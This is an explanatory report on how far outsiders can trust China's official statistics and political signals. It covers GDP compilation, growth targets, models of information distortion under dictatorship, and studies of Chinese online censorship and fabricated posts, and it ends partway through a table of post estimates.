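# How reliable are outside assessments of China's politics and economy?

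## What outsiders are trying to know, and what stands in the way

The Communist Party has governed China since 1949, and the country now has the world's second-largest economy. Governments, companies and scholars abroad need to judge how fast that economy grows, how secure China's leaders are and what those leaders plan to do next. But nobody outside the Chinese state can audit its statistics. Censors control the news media, officials sometimes stop publishing a data series that has become awkward, and the leaders seldom explain how they reach decisions.

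A shortage of information is only part of the problem. On October 19, 2026 the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS), the agency that compiles GDP and most national economic data, released its figures for the first nine months of the year. The state news portal China.com.cn printed dozens of these indicators in *中国发布丨国家统计局* (2026), including the number of live pigs in the country (425.33 million) and the fall in egg output (1.7 percent). A week later the Party's Central Committee met in Beijing for four days behind closed doors. It stripped 34 people of their seats as full or alternate members, all for "serious violations of discipline and law", according to *中共五中全會閉幕* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily. Political factions are harder to measure than livestock, but the contrast between detailed economic data and closed politics runs through the whole subject. *Measurement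 Muddle*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, drew on interviews with 15 economists and concluded that observers of the economy are "awash in data", yet those economists could not agree on whether to believe the GDP figures.

### The Party and the government

China has parallel Party and government hierarchies, and the Party's is senior. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) explains that the government carries out the Party's decisions. The two hierarchies extend down to small towns. Each province has a Party secretary who outranks the governor, and each city has one who outranks the mayor. The *Constitution of the Communist Party of China* (2023), in the English text published by the Party journal Qiushi, describes the Party as "the leadership core" of Chinese socialism. A foreign analyst who follows only ministers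 and governors therefore misses the officials who outrank them.

The Party has 100.3 million members, about 7 percent of the population. Above them is a Central Committee of 205 full members, which meets at least once a year in a session called a plenum. About two dozen of its members form the Politburo, and seven of those form the Politburo Standing Committee, the top decision-making body. Each of the seven also runs a major part of the system. Xi Jinping is general secretary of the Party, chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces, and state president. Li Qiang, the second-ranked member, is premier and runs the government. The third, Zhao Leji, heads the legislature, and the seventh, Li Xi, heads the Party's discipline inspectors. The people who set policy therefore also supervise the bodies that approve it, carry it out, and investigate those who fail to carry it out.

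Politburo membership can change between the Party's five-yearly congresses. The Congressional Research Service counted 23 members in April 2026, two of them under investigation. At the October plenum, the Central Committee removed Ma Xingrui and General Zhang Youxia and promoted General Zhang Shengmin, which would leave 22. Zhang Shengmin is now the only member of the military commission besides Xi, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

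The Party publishes short official accounts of many of these meetings, but no minutes and no record of who argued for what. Its organizing rule, democratic centralism, lets members debate a question inside a meeting but obliges them to uphold the result outside it, and new members swear an oath to guard Party secrets. Secrecy is also practical, because officials who could see a split at the top would start choosing sides. The public record therefore shows agreement. For example, the *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, gives the attendance (162 full members and 117 alternates) and a long list of achievements on which those present "unanimously agreed", with no sign of a debate.

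Insiders may not see much more than outsiders do. Frederick Teiwes, a historian of the Party, considers the leadership's workings largely opaque "even to highly positioned members of the elite itself". Geremie Barmé quotes him in the introduction to Wu Guoguang's *Lessons from the black box of Chinese politics*.

### How the NBS compiles GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a period, without counting anything twice. China's National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) calculates its quarterly figure from the production side, using a method it describes in *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Second Quarter*. For each sector, it takes total output and subtracts intermediate inputs, the goods and services used up in production. For example, it subtracts the value of a carmaker's steel from the value of its cars. The result is the sector's value added,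 and GDP is the sum of value added across all sectors.

The data come from statistical surveys and government departments' administrative records. The surveys cover farms, factories, builders, shops and service firms, and also collect prices, wages and employment. Businesses above a set size report more fully. The administrative records include tax receipts by industry and bank lending. Local statistical offices gather some of the data and pass it upward, although one economist told CSIS that Beijing now depends on local governments for data less than ever.

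The NBS publishes its figures about 15 days after the quarter ends, before much of the evidence has arrived, so it has to estimate and adjust. For a sector without complete accounts, it takes value added in the same quarter of the previous year and scales it by the growth of an available indicator, using the past relationship between that indicator and value added. It checks the results against one another and against other official series. When fuller annual accounts come in, it revises the year's figure and spreads the correction proportionally over the four quarters. An economic census can lead it to revise earlier years too.

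The last step turns money into quantities. If output rises 5 percent in yuan and prices rise 5 percent, the country has produced nothing extra. The NBS removes the price change sector by sector, either by dividing value added by a price index or by extrapolating from an index of physical volume, and it currently expresses everything in the prices of 2025. The price index that links the two totals for the whole economy is the GDP deflator:

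real growth = (1 + growth in money terms) ÷ (1 + change in the deflator) − 1

In the first three quarters of 2026, output was 107.11 trillion yuan, which the NBS's deputy head, Mao Shengyong, said was 5.7 trillion more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). Output therefore grew 5.6 percent in money terms, from about 101.4 trillion. The official real growth rate was 4.6 percent, which implies that the statisticians' price indices rose about 1 percent across the economy (1.056 divided by 1.046 is roughly 1.01). If prices had actually risen 2 percent, the same yuan total would mean real growth of only about 3.5 percent. If prices had been flat, it would mean 5.6 percent. An error of one percentage point in the deflator therefore changes real growth by about one point, even if the NBS has measured output in yuan correctly.

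### Growth targets and officials' careers

Each March the premier announces the year's growth target in his report to the legislature. The 2026 target was "4.5-5 percent, while striving for better in practice", according to Xinhua's *China releases full text of government work report* (2026). That is the lowest target since 1991, according to *China Bulletin* (2026), published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Growth was 5.0 percent in the first quarter, 4.3 in the second and 4.5 in the third, and Mao described the cumulative 4.6 percent as in line with the target.

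China's growth target works as an instruction to officials as well as a forecast. *The Strategic Logic of China's Economic Data*, from the New York research firm Rhodium Group, argues that Beijing uses the target to set expectations and incentives for lower-level officials, so that even a cut from 5 to 4 percent would change what local governments treat as urgent. According to *practising a correct view of political performance*, from the consultancy China Policy, superiors used to assess officials largely on GDP growth but have given more weight to other criteria since 2012. Growth evidently still matters, however. Dan Wang, then chief economist at Hang Seng Bank China, told Lionel Lim (2024), for *Analysts have long complained about fuzzy statistics from China*, that local officials sometimes overreport performance because "that's how they're evaluated and ultimately promoted".

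Xi has complained of the same thing. In December 2025 he demanded growth "without exaggeration" and said that those who act recklessly must be held to account, according to The Star's *China's Xi warns officials against chasing 'reckless' GDP* (2025). Early in 2026 the Party began a five-month campaign to correct officials' view of what counts as an achievement. The South China Morning Post reported that it was aimed particularly at local officials such as governors and mayors. One of its targets was "invoice-driven" GDP. China Daily's *Recalibrating officials' understanding of governance achievement* describes how a local authority offers rebates to shell companies, which register there and create a boom on paper. The campaign is good evidence that the leadership thinks the problem is real, but it doesn't show how large the problem is.

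The link between economic growth and promotion is much less certain than the standard account suggests. Michael Wiebe's *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021) collected data on the leaders of prefectures, the tier below provinces, and found no correlation between GDP growth and promotion, contrary to a large body of earlier work. *Meritocracy or Patronage*, a study of provincial officials from 1978 to 2020, found that economic performance did not improve their chances of promotion, while having worked with central leaders did. These findings weaken the idea that China selects its leaders through competition over growth, but they do less to weaken the idea that officials have a motive to inflate their figures. A mayor who believes that a missed target will hurt him has reason to report a good number, even if growth does not generally help officials get promoted.

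### Who does the assessing

Outsiders have interests too. Economists at the Reserve Bank of Australia study China because it is Australia's largest export market, and misreading its economy could lead the bank to set the wrong interest rate. The bank's *Interpreting Chinese Statistics* works out how much consumption, investment and trade each contributed to quarterly growth, since the NBS publishes more detail on production than on spending. A central bank gains little from a dramatic conclusion, but it works mainly with official data, so any flaws in those data carry over into its assessments.

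Commercial assessors have different incentives. Lim quotes economists from a credit insurer, a bank that operates inside China and Gavekal, a research firm. The insurer loses money if it misjudges who can pay. The bank needs the goodwill of Chinese regulators. A research firm sells its clients something they cannot get from the NBS website, which gives it a reason to find fault with the official number. The data behind its alternative are often proprietary, so outsiders cannot fully check them. Investors lose money on their mistakes faster than anyone else, but those who have already bought or bet against Chinese assets also benefit from persuading others to share their view.

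Academics publish their methods, which allowed Wiebe to test the promotion literature. But they may need visas, archives and Chinese co-authors, and a surprising result is easier to publish than a dull one. Journalists work to deadlines and can rarely question the leaders they cover. Wu, a former Party insider who became an academic in America, blames the rumors they print about power struggles mainly on the Party, which releases so little information that rumors are hard to check.

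Intelligence agencies may have intercepts and human sources that no one else has, but the public seldom sees the evidence. An agency also usually suffers more for missing a threat than for overstating one, which could bias its judgments toward alarm. CSIS suggests that policymakers, who use this intelligence, may themselves be driving the argument over Chinese growth, some because they fear a new economic superpower and others because they fear a debt crisis. These fears push growth estimates in opposite directions.

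### Independent checks and the five types of claim

Every source has some reason to be biased, so the most important question about a second source is whether it has the same reason. An independent check is evidence whose errors do not come from the source being checked. For example, if Chinese officials overstate exports to Germany, German customs officers have no reason to repeat the mistake in their own records. A foreign source is not independent if it relies on the Chinese data in doubt, as when a London bank builds an index from National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) series. Tax receipts are only a partly independent check on GDP, because the NBS already uses tax records to compile it. Ten newspaper stories do not count as ten pieces of evidence if they all trace back to one anonymous official.

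Different kinds of claims can be checked in different ways. Someone who says that Beijing is hiding a recession from an angry public is making separate claims about output, public opinion and motive, and the evidence may be strong for one and almost nonexistent for another. It helps to separate five types of claim.

*Physical facts* leave traces that people can observe without asking an official. CSIS obtained two photographs of part of Wuhan's Jianghan district, one from January 19, 2020, shortly before the city's Covid lockdown began, and one from February 4, during the lockdown. The later one shows far less activity. It is easy to infer that the lockdown was the cause, but the photographs alone don't establish this, since the Lunar New Year holiday also fell between the two dates.

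Claims about the *direction of change* only need to be right about whether something rose or fell. Official figures carried by China.com.cn show that property investment fell 20.6 percent in the first nine months of 2026 and the floor area of new homes sold fell 13.2 percent. Even if those figures were off by several percentage points, the market for new homes would still be shrinking, and officials have little reason to invent bad news. The claim has to specify new homes, however, because the area of second-hand homes sold rose 10.7 percent over the same period.

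The *level of an aggregate* is harder to know, because every component and every price index has to be about right. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Fourth Quarter* put China's 2025 GDP at 140.19 trillion yuan, with real growth of 5.0 percent. A growth rate stated to a decimal place is also hard to know, since it compares two such totals. Several of the economists CSIS interviewed accepted the long-run trend in Chinese growth but doubted the figure for any single year, which is a consistent position.

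Outsiders cannot directly observe *what people believe*, and people may have good reason to keep it to themselves. In August 2023, a crowd at the Mogao Caves, a tourist site in northwest China, cheered the retired premier Li Keqiang, and censors later deleted the video. A columnist for the Japanese newspaper Nikkei took the scene as proof that Li was still popular. He may have been, but cheers at one tourist site are weak evidence of opinion in a country of 1.4 billion people.

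Last, outsiders want to know *what leaders intend*, but the evidence may exist only in a few people's heads. The Party will hold its next congress in the second half of 2027. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that Xi was "widely expected" to secure a fourth term as Party leader. Six months earlier, the Congressional Research Service noted that he had not indicated whether he would seek one.

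## Theory: how information is distorted before anyone outside sees it

Much of what foreigners get wrong about China starts with information that was distorted inside the country. For example, a county official rounds up a figure, a citizen praises a policy she dislikes, an editor drops a story, or a ministry leaves a table out of its yearbook. Economists and political scientists have modeled each of these decisions. Most developed their models with company managers, Romania or Iran in mind, so the models suggest what to look for in China but cannot show that it happens there.

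### Targets and the people who report on them

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to track. Social scientists call this Campbell's law. If a school district judges teachers by test scores, for example, some teachers may change students' answers, which makes the scores false. Others may teach nothing except the test, in which case the scores are genuine but no longer show how much the children have learned.

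A Chinese mayor who is short of his growth target can report output that doesn't exist, or he can borrow money to build a road that few people need. Building the road adds to GDP, so an auditor who checked the figure would find nothing wrong. The problem is the debt, which his superiors may not be watching.

Jeremy Wallace, a political scientist at Cornell, applies this kind of reasoning to the whole Chinese system in his book *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* (2022). According to ThinkND's *Jeremy Wallace Lecture*, a summary from the University of Notre Dame, he argues that after the disasters of Mao Zedong's ideological rule, the leadership adopted a system of "limited, quantified vision" and steered the country by a small set of numbers. Problems built up in the areas the numbers left out, until Xi Jinping began to change the system. In her review of the book, Patricia Thornton recalls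 that as early as 2013, on a visit to Hunan Province, Xi warned officials not to reduce development to raising GDP or to treat some of their colleagues as heroes for growth alone.

If career incentives are the main source of distortion, the least accurate figures should be those that affect promotion and that superiors cannot easily check. Exaggeration should be most common when the true figure is just below a target, where a small lie makes the most difference. But a mayor who has had an exceptionally good year may understate it so that his superiors don't raise next year's target. A figure that affects nobody's career may also be inaccurate, because nobody gains much by getting it right.

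### The dictator's dilemma

Rulers depend on their subjects for information, but frightened subjects don't tell them much. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his 1998 book on the economics of dictatorship, uses the example of Nero, who often entered musical contests while emperor of Rome. Nero could not tell from a prize whether he had played well. Wintrobe concluded that the more power a dictator has, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid".

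Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Communist ruler of Romania, learned this in late 1989, when party officials assembled a crowd in Bucharest to hear him condemn unrest in another city and the crowd jeered. Video of the speech shows his shock, and within four days he and his wife were dead.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, retell this story and then test Wintrobe's reasoning with a mathematical model. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. If he is popular, the public always appears to support him. If he is unpopular, the public still appears to support him with probability q, which rises with repression because more people are afraid to be honest. Let p be the chance that he is popular before anyone looks at the crowd. After a show of support, the chance becomes:

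p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose p is 0.4. In a mild regime, where q is 0.1, a cheering crowd raises the chance that the ruler is popular to about 0.87. In a harsh regime, where q is 0.9, the same crowd raises it only to about 0.43, so the ruler and anyone else watching learn almost nothing from it.

The ruler must then decide whether to mobilize his security forces. Mobilizing guarantees his survival but costs money, though less in a more repressive state. In a mild regime, the opposition believes the cheering and stays at home, so he doesn't need to mobilize. In a very repressive one, nobody believes the cheering, but mobilizing costs so little that he always does it. At intermediate levels of repression, he may gamble that the support is real while the opposition gambles that it isn't. Ceaușescu took this gamble and lost. Wintrobe was therefore right that repression destroys information,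 but the most repressive rulers are not necessarily the least secure.

In the model, a very repressive ruler mobilizes police whether or not he is popular, so heavy policing is not evidence of how popular he is. Foreign commentators often take it as a sign that a government fears its people and has reason to. A sudden increase in policing in one city might still be informative.

Gehlbach and colleagues find that partly competitive elections can ease the dilemma, because a ruler who wins a vote he could have lost gives the opposition reason to believe he is popular. China's leaders lack this remedy because they hold no such elections at the national level.

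### Preference falsification and surprise revolutions

The economist Timur Kuran studied the same problem from the citizen's side. Preference falsification is his term for misstating one's views in public because of social or political pressure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) models how each person chooses whether to side publicly with the government or the opposition. Siding with either brings rewards that grow with the number of people already on that side, but misrepresenting one's opinion is unpleasant, especially for people with strong opinions. Nobody expects to change the country alone, so people ignore their own effect on the outcome. Each person therefore has a tipping point, a level of visible opposition at which joining it becomes worthwhile.

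Suppose ten citizens all privately dislike the government. One protests no matter what. Two will join once they see two people protesting. The other seven each need to see a different number, from three up to nine. The first person therefore protests alone, and the government looks secure. Then one of the two people waiting for two protesters has a bad week and decides that one is enough. When she joins, there are two protesters, so the other person who was waiting for two joins as well. That makes three, which brings in the next person, and so on until all ten are in the street. Visible opposition has grown from one person to ten, even though private opinion has hardly changed.

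This explains how a revolution can surprise everyone and still look inevitable afterward, once people feel free to say how much they hated the old government. Kuran's best example is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. The Shah thought the demonstrators were a fanatical fringe. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile and had every reason to look for weakness in the regime, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive it. In December 1978, the month before the Shah left, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. In his 1991 article *Now out of Never*, Kuran gave the same explanation for the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. People who hid their opposition had misled everyone, themselves included, about whether an uprising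 could succeed.

The theory's weakness is that quiet streets are equally consistent with a popular government and a hated one. Kuran chose revolutions because they were surprises, so his cases cannot show how many quiet countries had no hidden anger. Analysts should not cite calm in China as proof of support, or Kuran as proof of suppressed anger. Surveys can estimate how many people are hiding their views, but even a perfect survey of private opinion would have missed the important change, because it would have found ten unhappy citizens both before and after that bad week.

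### Why a ruler might let some bad news through

A ruler who silences everyone also silences people who could tell him about corrupt or incompetent subordinates. In *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (2009), a working paper, the political scientist Peter Lorentzen argued that a central government may itself want a fairly free press, because it has trouble controlling local officials and reporters can help to watch them. People usually think of press freedom under a dictatorship as the result of a struggle in which journalists push for more and the regime for less.

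The reports also inform the public. If citizens learn from the newspapers that people everywhere are as angry as they are, they may rise up together. In *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014), the published version of the model, Lorentzen finds that under some conditions the regime does best by allowing investigative reporting on lower officials and adjusting the amount to the level of social tension. This gives the regime much of the benefit of a free press without risking its overthrow.

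If this is right, outsiders can't infer from stories about a corrupt county chief that censorship is breaking down, or from a lack of such stories that county chiefs have become honest. An outsider who counts published scandals could even conclude that conditions are improving when they are getting worse, because a regime that follows Lorentzen's strategy permits fewer of these stories when tension rises.

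The model leaves out conflicts among censors. A provincial propaganda office may want to hide a scandal that Beijing would like to know about, because provincial leaders would be blamed for it. Missing news may therefore reflect a province's interests rather than a decision in Beijing.

The ruler in Lorentzen's model permits true reports because they are useful to him. Gehlbach and colleagues find, across models of propaganda, censorship and rigged elections, that people ignore a source that always lies, which gives him another reason to permit them. A government that wants people to believe a false figure when it matters has to publish many true ones. One proven falsehood therefore doesn't discredit every official number, and the next number may be false even after a long run of accurate ones.

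### What silence reveals

Sometimes officials publish nothing, and in theory their silence should be easy to interpret. The economist Sanford Grossman explained why in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), with the example of a merchant who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100 each. The merchant knows how many apples are in a box and may keep quiet, but he cannot lie, because the buyer can count them later and get his money back.

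Suppose the merchant says a box contains at least six apples. If it contained seven, he would have said "at least seven" and charged more, so the buyer concludes it contains exactly six. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty. A merchant with even one apple therefore has a reason to say so, and every merchant ends up revealing his number. Economists call this unraveling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts to report. The buyer's best policy is extreme skepticism, and the salesman's best response is to hide nothing.

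This logic implies that outsiders should assume the worst whenever Beijing withholds a number, but it depends on conditions that China does not meet. Grossman assumed that the merchant cannot lie, but officials may publish a false number instead of staying silent if nobody can audit their figures. Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, and noted that this was an extreme assumption. An official may also care more about his superior's opinion than about a foreign bank's.

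The accounting scholar Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers sometimes keep quiet about forecasts that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. One reason he gave is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast at all. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) explain in *Random Disclosure Costs* that a manager with bad news can pretend to know nothing, because nobody can prove otherwise. Investors mark the shares down for his silence, but less than they would if they were sure he was hiding something.

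How strongly silence suggests bad news depends on how often officials also fail to report good news. Suppose the chance of bad news is 0.3 beforehand, and officials suppress bad news 80 percent of the time. Bad news and silence then occur together with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If officials also fail to report good news 5 percent of the time, good news and silence occur together with probability 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The chance that silence means bad news is then 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.035), or about 0.87. If officials fail to report good news half the time, that chance falls to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.35), or about 0.41.

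| How often good news goes unreported | Chance of bad news, given silence |
|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 |
| 5 percent of the time | 0.87 |
| 50 percent | 0.41 |
| 80 percent | 0.30 |

Officials hide bad news at the same rate in every row. In the top row, Grossman's buyer is right to assume the worst. In the bottom row, good and bad news disappear equally often, so silence doesn't change the chance that the news is bad.

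An analyst rarely knows which row applies, but the history of a data series can help. If an agency has published a figure on schedule every month for ten years and then stops, innocent explanations are less likely, although a change of method is still possible. A missing figure means little if the agency has never published it or does so irregularly. Governments also keep some good news secret. Bertomeu and colleagues treat every obstacle to disclosure as a cost that outsiders cannot see, and announcing a successful weapons test could be very damaging.

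Officials' later disclosures can also suggest that they had been withholding information. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) considers investors who learn bad news from another source. If managers then release information showing that things are less bad than investors feared, they had probably been withholding it. Similarly, if a foreign estimate of unemployment alarms the markets and a Chinese ministry publishes a lower figure the next day, the ministry probably already had that figure.

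People are not naturally good at this kind of reasoning. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which one player knew a fact and could reveal it to another player or withhold it. Players disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, but many of those on the receiving end were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Foreign analysts of China seldom get such feedback, since they may wait decades to learn what was withheld. But they start from a very different position than laboratory volunteers, and those who already distrust Beijing may be too suspicious of its silence.

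### When five sources count as one and a half

One response to poor information is to collect more of it. This works well if the sources make unrelated mistakes, which partly cancel out, but badly if they make the same ones.

Suppose that n analysts estimate Chinese growth. Each estimate has a variance of s², meaning that s is the typical size of its error. The correlation between any two analysts' errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average of all the estimates is:

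s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

Averaging five analysts' estimates reduces the variance of the error to 0.2s² if the analysts are independent (r = 0), but only to 0.68s² if r is 0.6. For example, if each analyst is typically off by 2 percentage points, the average of five independent estimates is typically off by about 0.9 points, and the average of five correlated ones by about 1.6. The five correlated analysts are together about as accurate as one and a half independent ones. Adding more correlated analysts barely helps, because even a thousand could not reduce the variance below 0.6s². Two independent analysts would reduce it to 0.5s².

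Analysts of China can make the same errors because they rely on the same sources. They may adjust for inflation with the same official price index, call the same few professors in Beijing, or read one another's reports. An error in a shared price index would bias all their growth estimates in the same direction, no matter how many analysts there are.

The failure to foresee the Iranian revolution looks like a case of correlated error. Kuran notes that the Soviet Union, China, Britain, Turkey and Pakistan all stood by the Shah almost to the end. Their apparent agreement was weak evidence that he would survive, because they were all observing a population that hid its opinions. The evidence that governments failed to foresee the revolution is weaker for some of these countries than for the United States, because Kuran infers what Moscow expected from its continued support for the Shah, and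 governments sometimes back an ally they expect to fall.

Nobody can look up the value of r for a group of China analysts, so it is more practical to look for independent checks. A source with different data can add more information than a fifth source that uses the same data as the first four.

### Do China's leaders know any better?

The theories suggest that China's leaders may not have accurate figures themselves, even in secret. Officials with a motive to deceive foreigners about their province usually have a stronger motive to deceive the superiors who can promote or dismiss them. Xi's complaints about exaggerated growth suggest that he knows about the problem, but he may still not know the true figures.

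Still, China's leaders have ways to check information that no foreigner has. They can send inspectors, read police files and censored news stories, compare tax records with factory reports, and punish people who lie to them. These checks help less when they share a source, as when four ministries base their reports on figures from the same county office. Inspectors may also adjust their findings to please superiors and protect their own careers.

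How much the leaders know probably depends on the subject. They can have someone measure a grain harvest or trace a bribe. Their own popularity is harder to measure, because their power makes people afraid to answer honestly. A leaked internal report can therefore correct the public record on subjects the leaders are well informed about, but on other subjects even a genuine report may only show what somebody thought it was safe to tell them.

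## What studies of censorship, withdrawn data and pressure on researchers show

Someone in China has usually had a chance to block a Chinese blog post, official data series or professor's comment before it reaches a foreign analyst. Researchers have measured parts of this filtering by recording which posts censors delete, counting the statistics that disappear and asking scholars about any pressure they have faced. The filtering often makes China look better than it is, but it can also make it look worse.

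### What censors delete

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, tested the common assumption that Chinese censors mainly deleted criticism of the government. In the first half of 2011, their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites and then rechecked them repeatedly to see which had been deleted. The censors worked largely by hand and made most of their deletions within 24 hours, so the software could usually save posts before they were removed. The researchers collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and analyzed a random sample of 127,283. Censors deleted about 13 percent of posts overall.

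Posts on topics the researchers had rated highly sensitive disappeared only somewhat more often than the rest (24 percent, against 16 or 17 percent). Whether people might gather mattered much more. The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and traced each to a real event. When the event involved a protest or other collective action, the share of posts that censors deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst than at other times. The share was 1 point lower during bursts about government policy and 4 points lower during bursts about other news.

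Censors treated posts about collective action much the same whether the posts praised the government or attacked it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a rumor spread through Zhejiang Province that the iodine in salt protected people from radiation, and shoppers rushed to buy salt. Censors removed many posts about the rumor, although it had nothing to do with politics. On one local website, they also removed all the posts supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner who had a record of organizing people, even though the central government supported Chen too.

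The 2013 study could not include posts that a website's software blocked before publication, and these might have differed from the posts it did cover. King, Pan and Roberts therefore ran an experiment for *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014). Between April and July 2013, their team wrote 1,200 unique posts and submitted them to 100 Chinese social media sites. They randomly assigned each account either to praise the government over a protest and criticize it over something else, or to do the reverse. Posts about collective action were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other current events. Whether a post supported or criticized the government made no clear difference.

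The researchers also set up their own social media site inside China, closed to the public, and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it. They learned that sites could choose from a wide range of tools. In the experiment, 66 of the 100 sites automatically held at least some posts for review. They held 40 percent of all posts submitted, and 63 percent of those never appeared. The 2013 method would therefore have missed about a quarter of submissions. This gap matters less for the earlier result because the software was crude. It searched for keywords that both supporters and critics of the government used, and if anything it held back slightly more of the supportive posts.

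The theory permits less criticism than its summary suggests, because the researchers define collective action broadly. Their definition includes posts about anyone who has organized protests in the past, so a new album by Ai Weiwei counted as a collective action event. A government that deletes discussion of a dissident's music is suppressing some dissent, even if nobody is planning a march. Censors also removed criticism of censorship itself. In 2012 they blocked posts that mentioned Bo Xilai, a senior leader, for the six months between the start of an investigation into him and the Party's final action, according to Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*

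The two studies show that in the early 2010s people could often attack a policy or an official online without censors deleting the post. Complaints about a policy were therefore usable evidence that people disliked it. But an outsider who took a lack of posts about protests as evidence that nobody was protesting would have thought the country calmer than it was.

### What gets through

Censors can delete a large share of posts and still leave many on sensitive subjects. Qin and co-authors studied 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They estimate that this was about 95 percent of all posts published there in that period. They were surprised to find over 2.5 million posts with keywords about protests, 1.3 million about strikes and 5.3 million about corruption.

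These totals are somewhat too high. The researchers read 1,000 of the posts counted as protest posts and found that only 317 were about protests, which suggests a true total of about 800,000. Censors may also have removed some of the posts later, since a company had downloaded them every few days and collected some before the censors got to them. Even so, hundreds of thousands of posts discussed events that Chinese newspapers hardly covered.

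The posts also contained information that foreigners lacked. The researchers' list of strikes came from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster based in Washington. When they read the strike posts from the 100 busiest combinations of city and day, they found 23 strikes that were on the list and 14 that were not. Outsiders who used the list would have missed more than a third of the strikes discussed on Weibo on those days.

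Weibo was less impressive as a warning system. A simple alarm that went off whenever someone in a city used a strike keyword caught 115 of 130 strikes one day in advance, but it also went off on 30 percent of all city-days. The results on corruption are similar. The researchers compared 200 officials whom the authorities later charged with corruption with 480 similar officials who were not charged. In the months before the charges, an average of 3.9 posts linked each charged official to corruption, compared with 0.4 for the others. But most officials in both groups had no such posts. About a third of the charged officials and about a quarter of the others had at least one, so a single accusation was weak evidence that an official would be charged.

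Censors may also leave an accusation online because its target has already lost his protectors. Qin and colleagues considered whether the central government stops censoring accusations against officials it plans to charge, or plants them itself. They found no sign of this in the case of Bo Xilai, but one case can't rule it out. A wave of online accusations against a governor could therefore be evidence of his corruption, his political weakness or both.

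A later study by Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, examined the content of the protest posts more closely. Of 1,000 posts, only 15 called for action and only two gave a time and place. Many more described the cause of a protest, such as corruption or unpaid wages, and users shared them widely. These posts helped protests spread from city to city even without instructions. The researchers estimate that news of a protest on Weibo raised the probability of protests in other cities over the next two days by 34 percent of its average level, with an equivalent figure of 21 percent for strikes.

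This complicates the idea that censors know exactly what is dangerous. It also suggests that Weibo readers could miss coordination between protests in different towns. The surviving posts show plenty of anger at local officials but almost no organization, so unrest looks more local and spontaneous than it may be. Staff at China Labor Bulletin, a group that monitors strikes, told the researchers that strikers usually arranged the details in private messages.

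### Friction, flooding and paid posts

Margaret Roberts, who wrote the deletion studies with two colleagues, argues in her book *Censored* that deletion and punishment are only part of the system. The New Books Network summarizes her three categories of censorship. Fear deters people with threats. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to find, as when the government blocks a foreign website that people can still reach with special software. Flooding buries information under other material. In an interview for Henry Farrell's *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts says friction and flooding can redirect people without their noticing.

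Friction works because most people don't care enough about politics to go to any trouble, but in a crisis they may care a great deal. Roberts calls this the "Achilles heel" of friction in Stanford REAP's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. Foreigners who know that a news site is blocked may therefore underestimate how much Chinese readers learn during an emergency, while those who know how easy the block is to get around may overestimate how many people bother in an ordinary week.

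The best evidence on flooding comes from two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, an urban district in Jiangxi Province, which an anonymous blogger released in December 2014. In many of the emails, government workers reported comments they had posted online while pretending to be ordinary citizens. Chinese internet users call such people the "50-cent party", after a rumor about their pay. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 of these posts from the emails and estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million a year nationwide.

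To reach this number, the researchers first counted the leaked posts from a single year. The emails mentioned 202 Weibo accounts that existed only to publish such posts, and the researchers found 829 more in the district, for a total of 1,031, so they multiplied the count by 1,031 ÷ 202. They then assumed that the rest of the province and the rest of China had similar numbers of fabricated posts per internet user.

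| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked posts in one year | Direct count | 30,215 |
| All fabricated posts in Zhanggong | 30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202 | 154,216 |
| Posts per internet user in Zhanggong | 154,216 ÷ (468,461 people × 0.62 online) | 0.531 |
| Posts in Jiangxi | 0.531 × 20.06 million users | 10.65 million |
| Posts per internet user in Jiangxi | 10.65 million ÷ 14.68 million users | 0.7255 |
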